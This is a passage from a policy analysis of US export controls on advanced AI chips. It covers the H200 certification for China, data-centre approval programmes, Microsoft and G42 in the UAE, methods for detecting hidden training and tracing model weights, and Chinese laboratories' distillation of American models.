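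It is much harder to know what a model is for than where a customer has its headquarters. A company that trains a general language model is unlikely to announce that an intelligence agency will use it, and may not know this itself. But BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advises that training for any customer based in a D:5 country is a red flag, and that ignoring it could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

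Although neither document is a regulation, WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that they give exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement, since a company can no longer say it was not warned. A&O Shearman adds that a company that skips the checks may face a higher penalty if a violation occurs. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models, even if the company has not broken any rule.

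The guidance contains eleven red flags and seven due-diligence steps, including those in the Johor example. Some concern the data centre itself. An exporter should get written confirmation that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, and ideally visit it or send an independent auditor. A buyer who orders 5,000 H200s for a site with a small power connection probably intends to send them somewhere else.

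BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers. An H200 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. But 758 H200s, which need only about one megawatt, are enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule. An exporter that looks closely only at sites above the older 10-megawatt figure could easily miss a data centre that needs a licence.

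Another red flag is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that all its users are headquartered outside China. Commercial rentals to Chinese companies were generally legal in May 2025, so many providers that had done nothing wrong would have raised this flag. A provider that Alibaba used for AI training could not honestly have signed the attestation BIS recommended, and BIS wrote that unwillingness to attest "may be a red flag" too. The guidance thus discouraged rentals to Chinese companies 18 months before BIS introduced a licence requirement for the larger ones.

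### Companies that a listed company half owns

Screening customers against a list of restricted parties identifies only those named on it. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on listed companies to foreign companies in which listed parties hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Thompson Hine describes the rule as modelled on the "50% Rule" that the Treasury uses for sanctions. Lowenstein Sandler notes that it also counts shares held by unlisted companies that are themselves subject to the restrictions, which matters when a listed party owns its stake through a holding company.

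| Who owns the tenant | Would the Affiliates Rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| One listed company has 49 per cent, unrelated investors the rest | No |
| Two listed companies have 30 and 20 per cent | Yes, because their shares add up to 50 per cent |
| A holding company has 50 per cent, and a listed company has 60 per cent of the holding company | Yes, because the rule covers the holding company and so counts its whole share |

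In the last row, the listed company's economic interest in the tenant is only 30 per cent (0.6 × 50). A provider that multiplied the percentages would wrongly clear the tenant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* recounts that Trump had just met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and that China had agreed to suspend new restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. China responded with its own two-month extension from 10 November, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the consensus from the latest round of trade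 talks. Whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January probably depends more on those talks than on anything cloud providers do.

Until then, BIS's list-based restrictions apply only to the listed companies and addresses, according to Fenwick. An unlisted subsidiary of a company on the Entity List can therefore rent licensed H200s in Shanghai, unless it is a restricted party for another reason, such as being a military end user. The end of the suspension may not change this, because the H200 certification refers to parties on the list. This matters less for large rentals outside China, because under section 744.24 a parent in China counts whether or not it is listed.

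### Cost, privacy and small providers

The Commerce Department asked companies for their views in 2021, before writing the proposed IaaS rule. Most who replied worried about the cost. Some predicted that restrictions on foreign accounts would send customers to foreign competitors, and some doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled attackers can get around them. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, later told the department that it had "grave concerns" about the harm to these businesses and to users who value their privacy.

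The proposal drew such objections because it covered much more than AI. Its definition of IaaS included free trials, proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages faster, so it would have applied to many companies that had never owned an AI chip. The department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure is based on 25 affected companies, while the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, most of which probably do not sell computing power. This range is too wide to give much idea of what a typical provider would have paid.

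Nearly all those resellers have fewer than 500 employees. The department refused to exempt small companies, arguing that attackers would then use them. But it offered to let US resellers adopt their supplier's identification program, and to exempt providers of any size that had good enough measures against abuse.

Egan and Heim address the cost problem by setting a high threshold, which would affect only a handful of customers, mostly at large providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. A customer that spends tens of millions of dollars normally negotiates with a sales team, which may already check whether the customer can pay. Their scheme also needs only billing records and company documents, so providers don't have to look at customers' code or data.

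That answer is convincing for training runs as large as GPT-4's. It is weaker for the current rules, because a medium-sized provider can own 758 H200s and the H200 certification has no minimum. A small provider also has to spread the cost of a compliance officer over fewer customers.

A high threshold can miss models that are trained efficiently. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the operations estimated for GPT-4, so its developer could have rented the chips without reaching a threshold set at GPT-4's level. Egan and Heim expected that the government might have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient, but a lower threshold would cover more of the small providers and ordinary customers they wanted to leave alone. Chinese companies also rent chips to run finished models, which Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover.

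Egan and Heim accept that customers who care most about privacy might leave US providers for countries with looser rules. They therefore want other governments to adopt the same checks, and they want an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. They note that the United States could threaten to withhold its chips if persuasion fails.

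## What terms bind data centres in partner countries?

The United States also relies on customer checks when it sells chips to data centres in friendly countries. It wants to sell many chips there without letting China get them or the models they run. In October 2024 BIS created a programme for approving such data centres in advance. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote that programme three months later, but BIS never enforced the new version. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has obtained its own terms.

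### The Data Center VEU programme

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that BIS has approved in advance, so exporters can supply it without a licence for each shipment. BIS already had a VEU programme for companies in India and China. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a rule published in the Federal Register, extended the programme to data centres. Operators could apply from any country where the fastest AI chips needed a licence, except the D:5 countries. Approval covered most of the controlled items a data centre needs, including chips and network equipment.

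Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or a similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it, and describe any business with companies on the Entity List or US sanctions lists. They also had to explain how they would guard the building and the network, which employees could reach the chips, and how they would investigate a security incident. A cloud company had to describe how it controlled its tenants' access. BIS also asked how much computing each planned use would need, which would help officials notice operators ordering more chips than their customers could use.

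The applicant's government also had to approach the US Commerce and State departments with assurances that the technology would be safe in its country. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then assessed the operator's record and its willingness to let US officials review the site.

BIS set conditions in the approval letter to suit the risk. Its examples included keeping out anyone who works for a company on the Entity List and limiting how much computing power the operator could provide to "entities or countries of concern". The second condition resembles the later limit in section 744.24, except that BIS could set a different limit for each data centre. None of the examples mentions model weights, so an operator could meet all of them and still let an acceptable tenant take its trained model anywhere.

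Approved operators could move chips only between their own approved sites and could not pass them to another company in the same country. Every six months they had to report which chips they held, how they were using them and who their customers were. The H200 certification for China requires a list of Chinese remote users only once, before the export.

Withdrawing approval is easier than granting it. The committee that reviews VEU applications must agree unanimously to approve a company, but it can remove one by majority vote. BIS does not need to find a breach. In August 2025 it withdrew the VEU status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China without accusing either company of breaking the rules, and gave them 120 days to obtain ordinary licences. The factories kept the equipment they already had, and a data centre that lost its approval would presumably keep its chips too.

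### Universal and national authorisations

The Diffusion Rule split the data-centre programme into two types of authorisation. A company from the United States or one of the 18 listed places could apply for universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside D:5 countries and Macau. Companies from other countries could apply for national authorisation, which covered one country at a time. Companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau could apply for neither.

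Both authorisations limited quantities. A company with universal authorisation could keep at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one unlisted country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. With a million H200s, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 outside the listed countries, with no more than 70,000 of them in the UAE. A company with national authorisation could have bought the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H200s for one country by the end of 2027.

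Data centres under either authorisation had to meet security guidelines based on FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected American developers to need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. But it saw some risk of theft even when an approved company kept the weights in an allied country with good export controls.

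BIS therefore applied three paragraphs of the guidelines to weights stored abroad under the rule's licence exception, even in facilities that were not VEUs, according to the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. These paragraphs required dedicated devices and slow outgoing connections. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply, eight months longer than for most of the rule, but in practice they never had to.

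The same exception covered chips for companies in the listed countries. Each customer had to sign its own promise that, without BIS's agreement, it would not rent out the chips to train a model large enough to fall under ECCN 4E091 for a company from an unlisted country. The exporter had to send BIS this promise if the customer's chips reached a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s.

The November 2026 rule rescinds the Diffusion Rule's regulatory changes, including universal and national authorisation and the requirements for stored weights. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the Diffusion Rule's licence exception for chip manufacturers but removed several others.

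It is less clear whether the October 2024 programme has returned. A separate rule created it, so undoing the later changes should in principle restore the earlier text. But neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions it. If the programme is back, operators in Malaysia and Indonesia are obvious candidates for it, because they now need licences for chips.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

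G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close links to the UAE's government. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join its board. The companies also signed a security agreement negotiated with the US and UAE governments. US officials had worried about G42's ties to China, and the company had sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment.

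Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that, among other terms, G42 must check who its customers are and may not let Chinese companies use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. The training restriction is broader than the remote-access ban for China, which covers only restricted parties.

The treatment of weights was less settled. Smith said a second phase of the deal might involve exporting them, which Microsoft expected would need the US government's approval. He acknowledged that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside the data centre with its own entry restrictions.

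If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek penalties through arbitration in London without relying on the UAE's courts. This leaves part of the enforcement to a private company. Microsoft has a seat on G42's board, so it may learn of a problem before BIS does. But it also has a large investment in G42 and may hesitate to start a dispute that would damage that investment.

Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had approved chip exports to a facility that Microsoft runs in the UAE. The licence required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List.

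Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips to the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. The A100 is an older data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,992, so if Microsoft's comparison roughly follows TPP, the total is

(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 ≈ 409 million.

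At that size, renting just 3 per cent of the capacity to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold of 12 million in section 744.24.

Microsoft also said it was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. A chip can run a model only if the weights are in its memory, so the weights of some leading closed models are probably already in the UAE, under Microsoft's control. When Smith spoke to Reuters, he expected the government to decide on transfers of weights to the UAE. Now that BIS has removed 4E091, such transfers probably need no licence, and no general US export rule specifies how to protect the weights there.

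Later in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department announced that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not specify them.

### The approved list for the UAE

In July 2026 a BIS rule let certain organisations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that the rule mainly gives the UAE access to more licence exceptions, though some press reports described the chips as licence-free for the whole country.

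For chips, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires the ultimate consignee and all end users to be on an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. The only Emirati companies on it are G42 and its cloud business, Core42.

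The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. BIS says the two must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether moving their headquarters would be enough or whether Americans would have to own them. The rule also does not provide for the return of chips if the approval lapses.

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers an applicant's compliance record and its ability to follow the rules. But the rule doesn't require a customer list, a security plan, half-yearly reports or site visits, all of which were part of the Data Center VEU programme. It also has no terms on model weights or remote customers. The US government may have set some privately, since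 the rule follows a technology agreement the two countries made in May 2025.

The words "all end users" probably do not cover G42's cloud customers, because a cloud customer never receives the chip. If cloud customers did count as end users, G42 could rent out its licence-free chips only to the government and other companies on the list.

The approval does not override part 744 of the EAR. In July this made little difference to ordinary commercial rentals, but in November BIS added section 744.24 to that part. G42 can therefore import 50,000 H200s for Emirati customers without a licence, but it needs one to turn 758 of them over to Chinese companies.

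The rules for companies not on the list are less clear. In July BIS kept their licence requirement for the fastest chips by continuing to apply the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement to the UAE. BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November and did not mention the UAE in its summary of that rule. Exporters will have to check whether the amended text still covers these companies.

### How the terms differ from those for China

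| | H200s for China | Data Center VEU | Microsoft's data centres in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the promise? | The exporter, on behalf of the buyer and its customers | The operator, with assurances from its government | Microsoft to the US government, and G42 to Microsoft |
| Who operates the data centre? | Usually a Chinese company | A company that US officials have approved | Microsoft |
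| Who may inspect it? | BIS may check the exporter's statements, but the certification gives it no right to enter | US officials, on site | Microsoft itself, while BIS can demand Microsoft's records |
| What happens on breach? | BIS can refuse more chips and take action against the exporter | BIS can withdraw the approval | BIS can take action against Microsoft, and Microsoft can take G42 to arbitration |

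The choice of operator probably matters most. A company with headquarters and staff in the United States has more to lose from breaking a promise to BIS than a company in Shanghai does. Inspection is also easier in a friendly country. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, whereas in China its officers need the Ministry of Commerce's cooperation to visit a site.

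The published terms on model weights, however, are stricter in China than in partner countries. The H200 certification restricts who may receive weights trained on the chips, but neither the VEU rule nor the UAE list does. An Emirati company that trains a model on G42's H200s can generally give the weights to a company in Shenzhen, while a tenant in Shanghai may need BIS's permission to send its own model to Abu Dhabi. BIS may trust its partners to choose their customers well, but even a trustworthy operator has no reason to stop a tenant from moving its own model unless a contract or a licence requires it to.

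### Objections from host governments and critics

Host governments have objected to the terms because the terms give the US government a say in what happens on their territory. When the US issued the Diffusion Rule, the European Commission complained that it restricted chip exports to some member states, although the EU is a single market. The Trump administration accepted much of this criticism when it dropped the rule's ranking of countries.

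The Data Center VEU programme raises a more practical problem: operators must give a foreign government their customer lists. BIS partly addressed this by exempting applicants that cannot legally disclose the list. A government that refuses all inspections can still tell its companies to apply for ordinary licences, but BIS can attach similar conditions to those.

A host country that relies on American operators risks US authorities obtaining its data without its consent. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened. The risk comes from American law on access to data and exists without any export licence, but export terms that favour American operators make it harder for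 a host country to avoid.

Critics in the United States have doubted that the safeguards are strong enough. In 2024 Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a full briefing on the Microsoft agreement, and he worried about Chinese espionage in the UAE. In 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks replied to similar concerns about chip sales to the Gulf by saying that AI servers come in racks weighing two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. Counting racks would help detect smuggling, but it does not show who is using them over a network or whether someone has copied a model.

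The July 2026 rule revived the argument. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, reports critics' fears that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The November rule is a better answer to the critics than his, because it requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies even if G42 is on the approved list.

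Senator Elizabeth Warren also objected because BIS had promised to review "favorably" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company with links to President Trump's family. Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks.

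BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation, investments in the United States and export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also mentions the country's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The UAE's export controls are relevant to whether chips will stay in the country. The other reasons explain why Washington wants to reward an ally, but they are not evidence that G42 will check its tenants carefully.

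## Can anyone detect a forbidden transfer of weights?

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fills about one terabyte. Copying it over a 10-gigabit line takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. The original stays in place, so nothing is missing afterwards. A smuggler who takes an H200 out of a data centre leaves an empty slot in a server, and an inspector can look for the chip's serial number. The holder of a copied model can encrypt the file, halve its size by rounding the weights to four bits, or train the model a little further. A search for an identical file will then find nothing.

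Clause (vii) of the H200 certification also allows some copies of the weights and forbids others, so finding a copy does not prove a breach. Someone has to find out who received it and whether BIS had agreed.

### What each party can see

Nvidia knows which chips it sold and to whom. Each chip measures its power draw, temperature and memory use, but software on the operator's machine reads those figures, and Nvidia gets them only if the operator shares them. Verifying a chip's location, as some have proposed, would not show what the chip has produced.

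The operator sees much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what companies that rent out computing power can learn without reading their customers' data. These companies know who pays, which hardware each customer has and for how many hours, and a customer can hardly falsify the hardware or the hours. They monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre running, and some also record how busy each chip is. They do not normally collect a customer's code or data, including the weights.

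Operators meter the data that leaves the building, and sometimes charge for it. A large training run normally exchanges little data with the outside world, so the operator in Shanghai might notice a terabyte going out at the end of one. That would probably be the tenant's lawful download. A tenant with something to hide could spread the copying over 30 days, at about 390 kilobytes per second, or 0.03 per cent of the line's capacity. It could also download the model openly and send it to the third company a week later from its own office, where the operator would not see the forbidden transfer.

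Normally only the tenant sees the model and knows who has copies. The tenant also has the most to lose by admitting a forbidden transfer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on what others tell it or let it inspect. In the January rule, it promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certification. But the exporter submits descriptions of procedures and a list of intended customers, not a record of which models exist and who holds them. Inspectors who get into the data centre can count chips and ask for account records, but they cannot see a copy of the weights that has already left. BIS might learn of such a copy from a former employee or an intelligence agency.

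Theft makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a stolen model looks the same as a secretly sold one when it turns up on someone else's servers. Heim and colleagues judge that large providers' usual security is good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. A company that BIS confronts can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that it was hacked.

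### Recognising training from outside

An operator can often tell what kind of work its chips are doing. In each training step, the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how to adjust its weights (the backward pass) and adjust them (the optimizer update). Inference uses only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training is hard to disguise without slowing it down.

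Heim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, using only technical measurements. They caution that real data centres are more varied than such experiments, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if alarms are reported to the government.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in readings can reveal training. They recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine Nvidia chip models, including the H200, and trained a classifier on the data. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, catching 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of the others.

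Those are good results, but in their data more than half of the runs were training. Suppose an operator has 1,000 jobs, of which only 10 are training. The classifier would catch about 10 and wrongly flag

990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

others, so three out of four alarms would be false. The operator would need to follow up each alarm, for example by asking the customer.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried 20 ways of disguising training, such as mixing it with inference or slowing the chip down. The classifier still detected at least 90 per cent of the training for 15 of the 20 disguises when its own training data contained no examples of the disguise being tested. On the hardest cases, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

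This method works against a tenant, who controls only its own software. An operator that wants to deceive BIS controls the whole machine, so it can forge the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. To avoid this, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in an H200's power cable with a probe that the operator does not control, as described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. From five seconds of recording, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

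They then tried four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them caught at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by the fourth, except when a tenant trained only an adapter, a small add-on to a finished model, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of that training, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the update. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so an evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

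Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. To use their method, BIS would have to get probes into the building and probably keep people there to guard them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores a less intrusive option: metering a whole data centre's power consumption outside the chips and checking it for the regular rhythm of training. So far the power data come from a mathematical model, not a real data centre.

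None of this detects a breach of clause (vii) directly, because tenants in Shanghai are allowed to train models. It would be more useful if BIS licensed a large rental in Johor on condition that the Chinese customer only ran finished models there. The operator could then check the condition without reading anyone's data. That check may get harder, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models compute more while answering and fine-tuning becomes more powerful.

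The operator can also use its bills to work out the most computation a tenant could have done on its chips. If the tenant rented enough H200s for 10²² operations and then releases a model that took 10²⁴, at least 99 per cent of the training took place elsewhere. The model could still fall under clause (vii), which sets no minimum share of training.

### Can weights be traced back to chips?

Suppose BIS obtains a model from a Chinese military institute and suspects that it derives from a model trained on the H200s in Shanghai. BIS would have to show that the institute's model is a copy or descendant of the Shenzhen company's, and that the company trained its model on the licensed chips. The evidence for these two claims comes from different sources.

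The obvious evidence for the second step is a training log. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer regularly saves the weights and the data used between saves. A verifier reruns the training between some of these saves and checks that it produces the same weights. But *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have since found ways to construct false logs that pass the check and take less computation than honest training.

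Repeating more stretches makes cheating riskier. If a tenth of a log is false and the verifier repeats 20 stretches at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With 44 stretches, it falls to 1 per cent. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional repeats like these with quick "fingerprints" of how the model behaves during training. It reports little extra work for the developer, but the largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters, one five-hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

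A log also has to be tied to the right hardware. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes digitally signed records that link a particular file of weights to the type of chip, the start and end times and the training log. The signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but a tenant can sign a false record. The record would also name only the type of chip, while the licence covers particular H200s.

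The most direct solution would be for the chip to keep the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save and sign a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a short code calculated from those weights, and estimates that this is one to five years away. The paper also considers repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on the data centre, and the tenant would have to hand over its whole training record, including the data.

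A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic alternative, would let the tenant prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or the weights. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are still formalising and prototyping such proofs for training. The H200 certification requires no log, signed record or proof of any kind. For now, BIS would have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as bills showing that the tenant rented 1,000 H200s in the two months before its model appeared.

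### Tests of a model's ancestry

Showing that two models are related is easier than detecting a transfer. Fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights only slightly, and the new model's answers tend to resemble the original's. Lineage tests check for either similarity.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that an existing test based only on outputs, when tried on 176 language models, recognised 146 of 160 parent-child pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. BIS could use a test like this on the institute's model without having the Shenzhen company's weights, as long as it could get suitable outputs from both models.

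Results vary with the method and the models. *TokenPrint* (2026), which also compares outputs, gives a related pair a higher score than an unrelated pair about 86 per cent of the time. That accuracy might justify further questions but not a penalty. *modelDNA* (2026), which compares weights, made no errors on a set of models created for the purpose, but it is designed to give no verdict on some altered copies, including compressed ones. Compression is routine, so an innocent user's copy may be as hard to judge as a thief's.

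A positive result can also have an innocent explanation. Many Chinese companies build on the same published models, such as Alibaba's Qwen. If the institute and the Shenzhen company both started from Qwen, their models will be related even if neither sent the other anything. And if the Shenzhen company published its model with BIS's permission, anyone, including the institute, could have downloaded it.

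*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that some tests also cannot tell which of two related models came from the other. The company could then claim that it had received the model from the institute. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that could settle this. Developers shuffle their training examples, and the later ones leave a stronger trace in the finished model. If the institute's model reflects the order in which the Shenzhen company used its examples, it very probably descends from that company's training run. The test has a provable limit on false alarms, which would make it valuable as evidence, but BIS would need the company's record of the order to run it.

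### When the ability moves and the weights do not

Lineage tests based on weights are not meant to catch distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers inherits none of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts such pairs as unrelated. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation has become controversial because a competitor can distill a developer's model through an ordinary customer account.

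In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, or about four kilobytes of text, all 16 million answers would take up some 64 gigabytes, far less than the weights of a trillion-parameter model.

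Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which is not unusual for a business customer. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by looking across accounts, where it found the same kinds of prompt repeated tens of thousands of times, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It also traced some requests to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

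OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and harvest answers. Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts between May and July.

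The US government backed the companies in September. In a joint advisory on the practice, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these Chinese companies' model development and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training.

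*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the charges to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms, which Tian's point does not address.

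How much the Chinese models gained is less certain. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total about 150 million tokens, or 0.001 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which it trained V3. The effect may still not have been negligible, because small amounts of data can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason through problems. The agencies put the total for all six companies in the billions of tokens. But their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1 includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1, so GPT-5's answers can only have gone into later versions.

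Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest, since it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that distillation on this scale still requires advanced chips, which strengthens the case for restricting them. This is partly right, because the student model has to be trained on some kind of chip. But Anthropic also says distillation takes a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, so a company with few chips gains the most from it.

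Proving distillation from the finished student alone is difficult. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) improves detection by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself and measuring which candidate teacher's answers it has moved towards. A teacher's owner can also watermark its answers in advance with a slight statistical bias in word choice. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students trained on watermarked answers picked up the bias, and the test flagged about 80 per cent of their texts, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of texts from students of an unmarked teacher.

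Watermarks could help Anthropic or OpenAI identify who copied their models. They would help BIS less with models trained on licensed H200s, because the Chinese developer would have to insert the watermark and has no reason to do so.

### Checking the three undertakings

| Undertaking in clause (vii) | Who can check it? | What is likely to escape them? |
|---|---|---|
| No restricted party uses the chips, and they serve no forbidden purpose | The operator, and BIS if it gets the operator's records | Customers behind a reseller or shell company, and the real purpose of the work |
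| No unapproved transfer of weights | The tenant, or anyone if the weights are public | Private copies |
| No restricted party has remote access to a trained model | Whoever runs the model | Users behind someone else's account, and distillation through such accounts |

The undertaking about the chips is the easiest to check, because the operator has to open an account before anyone can use them. Identity checks can fail, but they leave records that BIS can compare with its own lists.

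Remote access to a trained model also leaves account records, but these belong to the company that offers the model, which may run it on its own Huawei machines long after leaving the data centre in Shanghai. The campaigns against Claude show how well a determined user can hide in such records. Anthropic was looking for fraudulent accounts, and it says that a single reseller network still ran more than 20,000 of them at once. A Chinese provider with a military customer may not want to look for accounts that hide who is using the model.

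BIS can realistically detect the publication of weights, since anyone can see a public download page and a lineage test can help if the developer has renamed the model. To detect a private transfer, it would need an informant, an intercepted message or the recipient's copy. The exporter vouches for all three undertakings but is less able than BIS to check them, because it has no access to the tenant's files or the operator's accounts and can only ask the operator and keep the reply.

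## Who is liable for a breach, and what has enforcement achieved?

If the operator's reply is false, the exporter faces the greatest risk of liability, because it vouched for that reply to BIS. The companies in China that break an undertaking may have promised BIS nothing.

### Who promised what to whom

Suppose the Shenzhen company in the earlier example secretly sells its model's weights to a company that nobody disclosed to BIS. If its rental contract with the Shanghai operator forbids the sale, the operator can close the account or sue. BIS cannot enforce the contract because it is not a party to it, and clause (vii) does not require the operator to include a ban on such sales. The sale is probably not an illegal export, since weights trained in China are generally outside the EAR now that ECCN 4E091 is gone.

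BIS would have a better case if the Shenzhen company had lied. Part 764 of the EAR forbids false statements to BIS, including those made "indirectly through any other person". That could cover a tenant that already planned the sale but told the operator otherwise so that the exporter could get its licence. It probably does not cover a tenant that signed up a year after the chips arrived, because no licence application depended on its answers.

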